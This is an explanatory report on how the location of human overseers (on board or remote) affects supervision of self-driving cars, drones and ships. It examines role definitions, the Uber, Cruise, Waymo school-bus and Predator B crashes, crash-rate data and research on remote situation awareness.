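# Human Overseers On Board and at a Distance: How Location and Shared Danger Affect the Supervision of Autonomous Systems

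## Who oversees an autonomous system, and from where?

Software steers an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or ship for all or part of its journey. Nearly every such machine in regular service still has a human overseer, whose job is to watch it and to correct, advise or stop it. The overseer may ride on board or work remotely, at a screen connected to the machine by a data link. Onboard and remote overseers see different things and act at different speeds, and a crash can injure only the one on board. It is hard to find out whether that danger makes anyone a better overseer, because so much else changes when the overseer works remotely.

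In late 2026, the most common overseer on the road is still a person at the wheel, since millions of private cars steer themselves only while the driver watches. Driverless taxis are far fewer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In the air, pilots ride in airliners, while distant crews fly the larger military drones. At sea, almost all merchant ships carry a crew, and uncrewed vessels are mostly small survey and naval craft.

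### Four people and a blocked lane

Suppose a self-driving taxi is on a city street with a solid center line. A delivery van has stopped in its lane, so the software stops the taxi behind the van. What happens next depends on who is overseeing the taxi.

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a vehicle under test. At the van, the safety driver checks for oncoming traffic, takes over from the software, drives round and hands control back. While the software is driving, the safety driver has to notice trouble whether or not the software flags it. If the taxi had swung out towards an oncoming bus instead of stopping, the safety driver would have had to brake.

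A safety monitor is an employee who rides in a robotaxi, often in the passenger seat, and has limited means of stopping it. The software drives unless the monitor stops the car. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, opened in June 2025 with monitors in the passenger seat, according to *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (The Irish Times, 2025). If the car has already stopped behind a van, the power to stop it doesn't help, and the monitor can only call the control room or wait.

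A remote assistant usually learns of the van only because the software sends a request. The assistant looks at the camera pictures and then answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path. The software does the driving throughout, and it works out whether and how to follow the assistant's input. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that its assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate the vehicles. Motional, a robotaxi developer, described a very similar case in its letter to Markey. An agent might propose two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area, and the car would make them only if its software found the way clear.

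A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates through the data link to take the taxi round the van, and is in charge while doing so. Baidu's robotaxis in China started out with remote operators who could take control if necessary, according to The Irish Times. Tesla told Markey that it permits remote driving as a last resort, with the takeover at 2 mph or less and a top speed of 10 mph afterwards.

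One company can use several of these arrangements at once. In February 2026, while Tesla was running its Austin service with remote staff, it told California's utilities regulator that its ride service in California always had a licensed driver behind the wheel.

### Assistance or driving?

Much of the argument about remote overseers is over whether they are assisting or driving, because responsibility for a crash tends to depend on that distinction. Companies usually make it using *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. Its central concept is the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination.

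In SAE's vocabulary, remote driving means that someone away from the driver's controls performs some or all of the driving task in real time, with authority to overrule the software. Remote assistance means that someone at a distance provides information or advice when the software meets a situation it cannot manage, while the software continues to perform the whole task. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

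In SAE's vocabulary, "remote" means away from the controls but not necessarily away from the vehicle, which matters for any study of danger. A person in the back seat who makes the car park itself by holding down a button on the key fob is a remote driver, although a crash would hurt that person as much as anyone else inside. The vocabulary also fits safety monitors badly. At Level 4, the software must deal with its own failures within set operating conditions, and SAE International classes everyone on board as a passenger. It defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, but an employee with a hand on a stop button plainly has one.

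BSI (2023), the British standards body, specifies that a remote driver is beyond line of sight of the vehicle. It also defines driving more broadly, so that someone who only watches the road from afar, ready to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, is driving remotely. BSI excludes all such interventions from remote assistance. A distant employee who has only a stop button and a duty to press it in time is therefore a remote driver under this definition.

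A group from German research institutes and industry has tried to settle the terms by examining the vehicle's driving software rather than the person. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) divide that software into three stages. The "sense" stage detects and classifies objects and predicts where they will go, the "plan" stage selects a behaviour, a path and a speed, and in the "act" stage controllers and actuators turn the plan into motion. Human input at the "sense" or "plan" stage counts as assistance, while input at the "act" stage counts as driving.

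The equipment on the desk therefore does not determine whether a person is driving remotely or assisting. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has halted before a shadow its software cannot interpret. A person at a replica steering wheel steers straight ahead, as if to drive over it. If the software uses that movement only as evidence that the road is clear, and then plans and executes its own motion, the person has assisted. German law fits this distinction fairly well. Since 2021 it has provided for a "technical supervisor", who may assist by releasing or suggesting a manoeuvre that the vehicle must check and can refuse. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025, for a trial period of five years.

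This definition is the clearest of them, but outsiders rarely know enough about the software to apply it. Waymo told Markey that it does not use remote drivers. It also described a tool that a specially trained agent could use to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a fast lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Such a prompt would count as assistance if it enters the planning software, but as driving if it goes straight to the controllers.

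### When advice settles how the car drives

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, objects that the distinction obscures who makes the decisions. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists things an assistant may have to judge: what an unusual traffic signal means, whether a shape ahead is a person or a trick of the light, and when a car may enter the opposing lane to get around an obstruction. An assistant who approves a path across the solid line, as in the case of the delivery van, has made a driving decision, even though the software turns the wheel.

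The companies answer that remote assistants only advise the car. AVSC (2023), a best-practice guide from a consortium of self-driving firms, describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". Waymo (2024) compares its service to phoning a friend, with the car in control before, during and after the call. Waymo has also published a video in which one of its cars delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

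*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Two years earlier, according to *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025), a remote assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a moped rider who had right of way fell.

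The cyclist and school bus cases are compatible, and together they suggest that a car's power to refuse advice is useful when the car has its own evidence against that advice. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the planned path, which gives the software independent grounds for holding back. With the bus, the software had requested help interpreting the scene and apparently had no evidence strong enough to override a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues concede a related weakness. When an assistant declares an area drivable, the software may ignore an object it had previously detected there, so they want the assistant to keep watching in such cases.

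Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that a person whose answer changes what the vehicle does shares in the outcome, and that asking is a waste of time if the answer changes nothing. But a request that changes nothing can still be a precaution. Waymo states that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, but nobody outside the companies can tell how often an answer is decisive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on replies from seven companies, records that all seven declined to disclose how often their remote staff step in. It also cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt that cars reliably ignore dangerous advice.

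*Human Roles* distinguishes an operator, who controls the motion continuously, from a supervisor, who watches and steps in unasked, a decider, who responds when the software prompts for a decision, and a responder, who deals with crashes and stranded vehicles. Koopman adds people on standby and people who do maintenance. Each of these roles can be filled on site or at a distance. This division is more useful than Koopman's suggestion that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably be called driving. That suggestion seems too broad, because a person who answers one yes-or-no question about a stationary car needs much less from the data link than a person who steers it through traffic.

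The difference between a supervisor and a decider matters most here because it concerns who has to notice that something is wrong. A safety driver is a supervisor, while Waymo's remote assistants are mostly deciders and sometimes responders. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reported. Even an alert, well-trained decider can do nothing about a mistake that the software has failed to recognise.

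### What else changes when the overseer gets out

If a company moves a safety driver from the car to a desk, with the same duty to watch and intervene, four things change together.

The first difference is how much information the overseer gets. In the car, the overseer looks through the windows, hears which side a siren is on and feels the brakes. An overseer at a desk gets only what the sensors capture and the link carries, and Koopman mentions that directional sound, bumps and shakes, and decent pictures at night are likely to be lost. The second difference is delay. Images usually take a fraction of a second to reach the desk, and commands take about as long to travel back. Someone who joins in the middle of an event needs longer than that to understand it.

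The number of machines per person also tends to rise when oversight is remote. A safety driver has one car, while a remote worker might cover several, which Koopman notes is part of the commercial appeal of remote staff. Waymo's assistants work from a pool and take whichever request comes next. Finally, remote overseers are not exposed to harm if the machine crashes. Overseers on board are, which safety writers call shared fate.

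If crashes become more frequent after the move, it could be because the overseer has poorer information, faces a delay, divides attention among several cars, or no longer has anything to fear. A single difference in crash rates can't show how much each of these four changes contributed. An unchanged rate would be just as hard to interpret, because a benefit from one change can hide a harm from another.

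Comparisons between real fleets are less clear than this because companies seldom move a supervisor out of the vehicle without also changing the job. They usually replace the onboard supervisor with a remote worker who makes decisions. They also tend to do this once they trust the software, so cars with people on board are often running less mature versions and would have a different crash rate regardless of who was supervising.

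To isolate the effect of danger, an experiment would have to hold the information, delay and workload constant and vary only who could get hurt. One possible design is based on SAE's back-seat remote driver. An experimenter could install the same console, with the same camera pictures and artificial delay, in the back of a car for half the trials and in a building for the other half, with one vehicle per person throughout. The person in the car would also feel it brake, so the chair in the building would have to reproduce that motion.

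## What do accident records show about overseers on board and at a distance?

Information, delay and workload all vary between real crashes, so crash records cannot replace that experiment. But some crashes leave logs accurate to a fraction of a second, which investigators have used to work out what an overseer could see, how long there was to act and who was in danger. That is enough detail to reasonably ask, in each case, whether an overseer's fear for their own safety would have changed the outcome.

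That fear might make an overseer react sooner or more forcefully once trouble is visible, if there is time to react and the trouble looks dangerous to the people on board. It might also affect behavior hours earlier, by keeping someone's eyes on the road while nothing is happening or by making a pilot refuse to fly a faulty aircraft.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo belonging to Uber was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one safety driver behind the wheel. At 9.58 p.m. it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The safety driver was not injured. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

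The NTSB obtained the log of the driving software and the video from a camera that faced the driver. Together they give the following sequence. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
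| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; software predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the path; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the path; withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
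| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software took so long to recognise the danger because it discarded an object's past movements every time it reclassified the object. The woman had been walking across the road for several seconds, but after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software finally placed her in the car's path, stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then withheld braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid violent stops for false alarms. It did not warn the driver until that second was over.

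Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes whenever its own software was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, so the system would probably have performed less well on the road. Still, with that system off, the car relied on the safety driver alone for hard braking in an emergency.

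The driver had time to prevent the crash. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 45 mph in roughly 22 metres. Full braking 1.1 seconds before the point of impact would therefore have been enough. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to recognise a hazard and press the pedal, she had to notice the woman about 2.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

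A remote overseer would have had a harder task. On the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Someone watching that video with no delay and the same 1.5-second reaction time would still have hit her at over 30 mph. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person there could see considerably better than the video suggests, but the driver wasn't looking ahead.

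The Tempe crash is relevant to shared danger even though a pedestrian poses little threat to someone inside a large car. When the safety driver looked down, she did not know what the next hazard would be, and it could have been a lorry stopped in her lane. The risk to her own life did not keep her watching the road. Over the 31.5 minutes for which the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking at the bottom of the console, where her phone was. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. At 45 mph a car covers a third of a mile in that time.

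A defender of shared fate could argue that the Uber operator felt no risk. This is plausible, since Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its records since September 2016 listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and the Uber car had hit something in only two of them. But the argument weakens the case for shared fate, because most overseers on board watch machines that nearly always work. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually been right. It has since found over-reliance in private drivers too, and in March 2026 named it as a contributor to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's system that steers the car while the driver watches.

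The log also records that about 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the driver took control within three seconds. So she did respond to prompts, but she had stopped looking for hazards that nobody had pointed out to her. Looking for such hazards is part of a safety driver's job but usually not part of a remote assistant's.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB accepted that a new tablet had made the monitoring task simpler, but found that removing the second person increased the demands on the driver and took away a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat would have seen the phone without putting the driver in any more danger.

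The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras that recorded its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, it put a second person back in its cars and began checking drivers' attention in real time, and prosecutors charged the driver. All of these measures rely on someone else noticing that an overseer has stopped watching, and none relies on the overseer's own danger.

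### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi was crossing Market Street in San Francisco with nobody inside. In the next lane, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged their timelines. The remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and none was continuously watching the robotaxi that crashed. They joined when it opened a connection.

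| Seconds from impact | Car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| -2.9 | Travels at 17.6 mph as the Nissan hits the pedestrian | Not connected |
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph; software registers a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.78 | Stops | Not connected |
| 1.83 | Sets off to pull over, dragging her | Not connected |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement | Connected by the 5-second mark |
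| 5.8 | Wheel slip causes the software to begin stopping | Receiving sound and pictures, slightly late |
| 8.8 | Comes to rest after about 20 feet | Receiving sound and pictures |

The car kept driving because its software had located the pedestrian incorrectly. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed a less cautious response to side impacts, which was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

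According to Cruise's notes from later interviews, one remote assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one assistant declined an interview and the other never replied. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

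Even if the remote assistants saw as much as the fullest account suggests, they could have done little. If the connection opened at the five-second mark, they had just under four seconds before the car came to rest. In that time they would have had to make sense of an unfamiliar scene from delayed images, realise that a woman was under the car and get a command to the car. The car did not wait for their guidance before moving. A remote assistant who feared for their own life would also have run out of time.

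A person on board the Cruise car would probably have done better. Exponent, which Cruise hired, concluded that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman, a critic of the company, argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Their agreement is good evidence because they had opposite reasons to slant their conclusions.

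Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Koopman thinks an onboard supervisor might have slowed down as the danger developed, because the pedestrian had stopped in the Nissan's lane almost five seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent judged that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her anyway, and mentioned surprise, glare and the windscreen pillar as possible reasons. A cautious driver might well have slowed down on seeing someone stranded in the next lane. But once she landed in front of the car, nearly anyone would have needed more than the remaining 0.78 seconds to recognise the scene and brake.

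In this case, a safety driver on board would have kept the car still because they had felt the bump, had a brake pedal underfoot and did not want to hurt anyone. Personal danger would have had little to do with it, because a person trapped beneath a car does not threaten the driver.

The remote staff's conduct in the following minutes is harder to excuse, since they were no longer short of time. A bystander phoned the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. The remote staff described the accident as a minor collision. Cruise's incident team in San Francisco relied on that description and took two hours to raise the severity rating. At 3.45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from data held at the remote centre that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The first record of anyone at Cruise asking the remote staff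 what they had seen is from 10 October.

Distance alone doesn't explain the silence, although people who had just been in the crash themselves might have raised the alarm faster. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the Santa Monica case, in which the Waymo agent who phoned for help was in Michigan and in no danger. The agent called even though the child had walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Training and a clear procedure would explain the difference at least as well as danger. Koopman notes that Cruise had a written plan for incidents but abandoned it that night as too laborious.

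### A school bus in Austin

The remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus had an easier task than Cruise's staff. The car was stopped, no collision was imminent, and it could safely have stayed where it was.

According to the NTSB, on 12 January 2026 the Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction on an undivided street, in clear daylight, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. A fourth passed on the Waymo car's side of the road while the software's question to the assistant was unanswered. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, then gave the wrong answer, and the Waymo car drove on, followed by the vehicle behind it.

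The NTSB has not explained the mistake. The pictures may have been poor, or the assistant may have rushed or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus had finished loading. Better cameras would help only if the pictures were poor.

A person in the car would probably have answered correctly if their job was to look, because strobing red lights are hard to miss from across a street. But the five other vehicles that passed the bus presumably had drivers with a direct view, and they passed it anyway. Passing the stationary bus endangered the children but not the people in the vehicles. This would still have been true if the assistant had been sitting in the Waymo car, so fear for their own safety would not have affected the answer.

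The January mistake was also one of a series, and the others may not have involved a remote assistant. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a software defect. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arms. Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet by mid-November 2025, two months before the assistant's wrong answer.

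The update does not seem to have solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 to determine whether the remedy had failed. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the update. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

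The NTSB has published only a preliminary account of the January incident, in March, and has not yet determined a probable cause. Audacy reported that the agency has since begun investigating another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. It would be most useful to learn from investigators how many of these cars had requested human help. If most had not, the incidents were largely software failures that no remote assistant had a chance to correct.

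Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that the company could instead have put safety drivers in the cars. This would have changed the overseer's role as well as their location, since a safety driver can brake without being asked if the car starts to move.

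### The drone at Nogales

In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, the people in danger were outside the vehicle. The 2006 crash of a US border patrol drone is more useful for examining the effect of shared danger, because it could easily have killed a pilot on board if there had been one.

The aircraft was a Predator B, a large drone that the armed forces call the MQ-9. US Customs and Border Protection was flying it along the Mexican border. According to AeroSafety World (2007), it crashed in a remote area near Nogales, Arizona, at about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April, eight hours after take-off, and injured no one.

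The pilot sat in a ground control station with two consoles, either of which could fly the aircraft. During the flight his console froze, so he switched control to the other one. This shut off the engine, according to the NTSB's explanation in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. Each console had a "condition lever" that had to be fully forward to keep the engine running. On the second console the lever normally sat in the middle, which cut off the fuel once that console was in control. The pilot did not use the checklist for frozen consoles, which included matching the levers before switching.

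FlightGlobal reported that losing the engine also disabled the transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic controllers. The drone tried to follow its "lost-link" profile, a flight plan meant to hold it somewhere safe until a failed radio link is restored, but it could not stay airborne without power.

*Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (NTSB, 2007) gives the probable cause of the crash as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. He had 3,571 flying hours, but the NTSB recorded only 27 of them on the Predator B. The agency also blamed repeated, unfixed console failures and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures. The consoles had frozen 16 times in the four months before the crash.

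Danger may not have helped at the moment of the switch. A pilot whose controls have just frozen, and who expects to die if they stay frozen, has more reason to hurry and may be more likely to skip a step. Pilots on board also use checklists, because wanting to survive does not make their memory reliable. Being in a cockpit would have helped in other ways, because the pilot would have had no second console to transfer to and would have noticed at once that the engine had stopped.

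The risk of dying might have made a large difference before take-off. Few pilots would board an aircraft whose controls had frozen 16 times in four months, and few managers would ask them to. The pilot, who had 27 hours on the type, might also have insisted on having the instructor beside him. This is conjecture, since nobody has asked him or his managers what they would have done. Even so, it is the most plausible way shared danger would have changed any of these four outcomes. It would have affected maintenance and the decision to fly far more than how closely the pilot watched his screen.

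### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Four cases cannot show how often either kind of overseer fails, because that requires accident rates. The best-known rates look worse for remote crews. Older US military figures put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft at about ten times that of crewed aircraft. The Army had 49 accidents per 100,000 flying hours with uncrewed aircraft and 4 with crewed aircraft. The Air Force lost about 4 MQ-9s per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.4 crewed aircraft. These figures are for earlier fleets, so current rates may differ.

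Accident records are a poor measure of how well remote pilots do their job, as the Nogales crash illustrates. The Predator B has one engine, and when it stopped, so did the transponder. An aircraft with more backups would survive some failures that destroy a drone. The technology was also new, the consoles froze about once a week, and the pilot had little experience with the Predator B. With military drones, commanders can also send them into weather or enemy fire where they would hesitate to send a crew, and can accept the loss of a cheap airframe more readily than that of an expensive one.

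Counting accidents per flying hour creates a bias in the other direction, because it makes long-endurance drones look safer. Take-off and landing are among the riskiest parts of a flight, and a drone that flies all night spreads one of each over many hours. Counting accidents per flight would probably make the difference between crewed and uncrewed aircraft look larger.

Whether the lack of backups distorts the comparison depends on the question. Designers install second engines and duplicate controls partly to keep the people on board alive, and commanders avoid some missions for the same reason. Cheap airframes and risky missions are therefore consequences of leaving the crew at home, and they should count when asking whether aircraft are safer with people on board. But a test of whether pilots are more careful when they are in danger would have to exclude these factors, which isn't possible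 with the military figures. The tenfold difference could include a large effect of the pilot's own danger or none at all.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars, which have nobody on board to oversee them, had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures come from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The study covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and is summarised in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

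The researchers had to filter the crash reports to make the two groups comparable. Robotaxi companies had to report incidents as slight as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The team removed duplicates and incidents in which the software was not driving. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged, from the damage and injuries, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 crashes per million miles. A 68% reduction implies about 4 per million for human drivers.

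This result seems sound, though it depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report. If they included some Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, Waymo's advantage is larger than 68%. By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

The human drivers in this comparison risked injury in every crash they had. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, noted that people drive while impaired or drowsy and that their attention lapses. The danger doesn't prevent this. But these people were driving, which is a different task from watching a system drive.

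The 68% also reflects Waymo's software more than its remote assistants, who have no part in most of the driving. A crash rate leaves out any of their mistakes that don't cause a crash, so an incident like the one in Austin, where the car passed a school bus but hit nobody, would not appear in the figures.

Comparing Waymo's crash rates with and without an overseer on board would be more relevant here, but the same data do not allow it. Besides its 64 driverless crashes, Waymo had 25 police-reportable ones in the same years while a person was supervising the software. IIHS could not calculate a rate for those 25 because it did not have the number of miles driven under supervision. US rules require companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but IIHS found that the other companies do not.

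That gap also limits what anyone can learn from Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, where the company has started removing its safety monitors. Crash reports to NHTSA can show the number of collisions, but not the distance driven with and without a monitor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there were ten crashes with a monitor on board and five without. The monitored cars would have a fifth of the crash rate of the others if they had driven ten times as far, but four times the rate if they had driven half as far.

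A crash rate for Tesla's remote drivers would have to be calculated from only the miles they drove. They take over only as a last resort and at very low speed, so those miles are few. They also start where the software has already got stuck, presumably often in a tight spot. Even an excellent driver could easily have a high crash rate per mile in those conditions, along with a low rate of injury. A fair comparison would be with people on board who had to free the same cars from the same places.

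## What can an overseer on board perceive that a remote one cannot?

Crash rates don't measure what the overseer could see and hear before a crash. Researchers who study how people work with machines call a person's knowledge of what is happening around them "situation awareness". The definition most of them use, published by the American engineer Mica Endsley in 1988, has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what will happen next.

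### A ball rolls into the road

Suppose a self-driving taxi is going down a residential street with a safety driver at the wheel. Some children are kicking a ball on a green to one side. As the taxi gets closer, a parked van hides them. Then the ball rolls out in front of the van.

The safety driver sees the ball and perhaps hears a shout just before it appears (perception). Having seen the children a few seconds earlier, the driver knows whose ball it is (understanding) and expects one of them to run after it (anticipation). The driver's foot is therefore on the brake before any child comes into view.

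If the same person watched the taxi's whole journey on a screen, the ball might be harder to see and the shout might not come through at all. But once this remote supervisor noticed the ball, they would reach much the same conclusion as they did in the car, because they would have seen the children too.

The software has stopped the taxi for the ball and prompts a remote assistant to say whether the road ahead is clear. The assistant sees a ball against the kerb, a parked van and an empty road. The picture may be excellent, but nothing in it shows that there are children behind the van. Better equipment might remove the supervisor's difficulty, which was in perceiving, but a sharper picture would not help the assistant, whose difficulty is in understanding the scene and anticipating what could happen.

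People do not always work through the three levels in order. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) asked ten British drivers to watch eight silent clips filmed from a moving car. When each clip stopped, the drivers described aloud what was happening and what might happen next, and they mixed explanation with prediction. Ten people are enough to show that this happens, but not how often. The levels are still useful for working out where an overseer's knowledge fell short.

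### What does not reach the desk

Most of what distance takes away is at the level of perception.

| Cue | What it tells someone on board | What usually reaches a remote overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | How hard the machine is braking, turning or rolling | A speed reading and the movement of the picture |
| Vibration | A rough surface, a flat tyre, something under a wheel | Nothing, or a noise |
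| Sound | A horn, a shout, the direction of a siren | Whatever the microphones pick up, mixed with wind and the noise of the control room |
| Smell | Smoke, fuel, hot brakes | Nothing, or an alarm from a detector |
| Depth | How far away things are, from using two eyes and moving the head | A flat picture, sometimes with measured distances |
| Peripheral vision | Movement at the edge of the view | As much as the cameras cover and the screens have room for |

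Alan Hobbs, who has studied remote pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a similar loss for aircraft. Pilots on board can hear the engine, feel the aircraft move and smell a fire, all of which pilots on the ground must learn from instruments. Seafarers call their feel for how a vessel is moving and responding "ship sense". In rough seas, crews often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand to feel what the waves are doing to the ship. Porathe and colleagues (2014), who studied shore control centres for uncrewed ships, think a person at a desk cannot do this.

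In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) observed five people who worked with Phantom Auto, a remote-driving company, as they moved loads around a warehouse on a pallet jack, a low truck that lifts and carries pallets. Each drove it both while standing on it and remotely from a desk. Drivers on board complained of violent rocking when they crossed the metal plate between the loading dock and a trailer. At the desk they felt no rocking, but some still slowed down for the plate because they could hear it. One explained, "I am remembering the effect it had on me when I was there."

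When the sound failed but the cameras still worked, the operators often drove faster. One of them said, "I can't hear the damage I am doing." Normally, a metallic screech was their first sign that a broken pallet was dragging under the truck. So sound can partly substitute for vibration, at least for people who have felt the vibration. A company could cheaply fit good microphones and have its remote staff spend time in the vehicles.

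All five worked faster on the truck than at the desk. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two positions, but it can't show how much of the difference came from missing cues, because the video link often lagged during the trial and would have slowed anyone who depended on it.

Several rows of the table reflect what companies have chosen to install more than what being remote makes impossible. A laser scanner measures distance more accurately than human eyes, and a smoke detector works in an empty car. Low light is harder to compensate for, as the Uber car's video from Tempe showed. Motion is probably the hardest cue to reproduce, because the remote overseer's chair would have to move.

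### How long it takes to understand a strange scene

A remote assistant often has to make sense of a street they haven't seen before. Mutzenich measured how long this takes when the car has already stopped. She filmed clips with a 360-degree camera on the roof of a car parked in front of things that driving software might not be able to handle, such as cones across an entrance, a closed gate, a dead end and a scooter lying in the road. She then asked 52 drivers, 47 of whom gave usable results, to watch 60 clips each and decide whether the car should carry on, turn left, turn right or reverse.

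The drivers watched half of the clips on a monitor, dragging the picture with a mouse to look around. They watched the other half in a virtual-reality headset, where they only had to turn their heads.

| | Monitor and mouse | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decide | 5.8 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision | 92% | 96% |

On the monitor, deciding to reverse took about 50% longer than deciding to carry on, presumably because people had to look around and rule out every other way forward. The headset may have helped with this. It filled about 90 degrees of a participant's horizontal view, compared with about 60 for the monitor, while a person in a car can see roughly 180 degrees and also turn their head. Participants were equally remote from the scenes in both conditions, so some of the time people lose at a desk is due to the display. However, many participants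 found the headset very uncomfortable, so it may not suit a whole shift.

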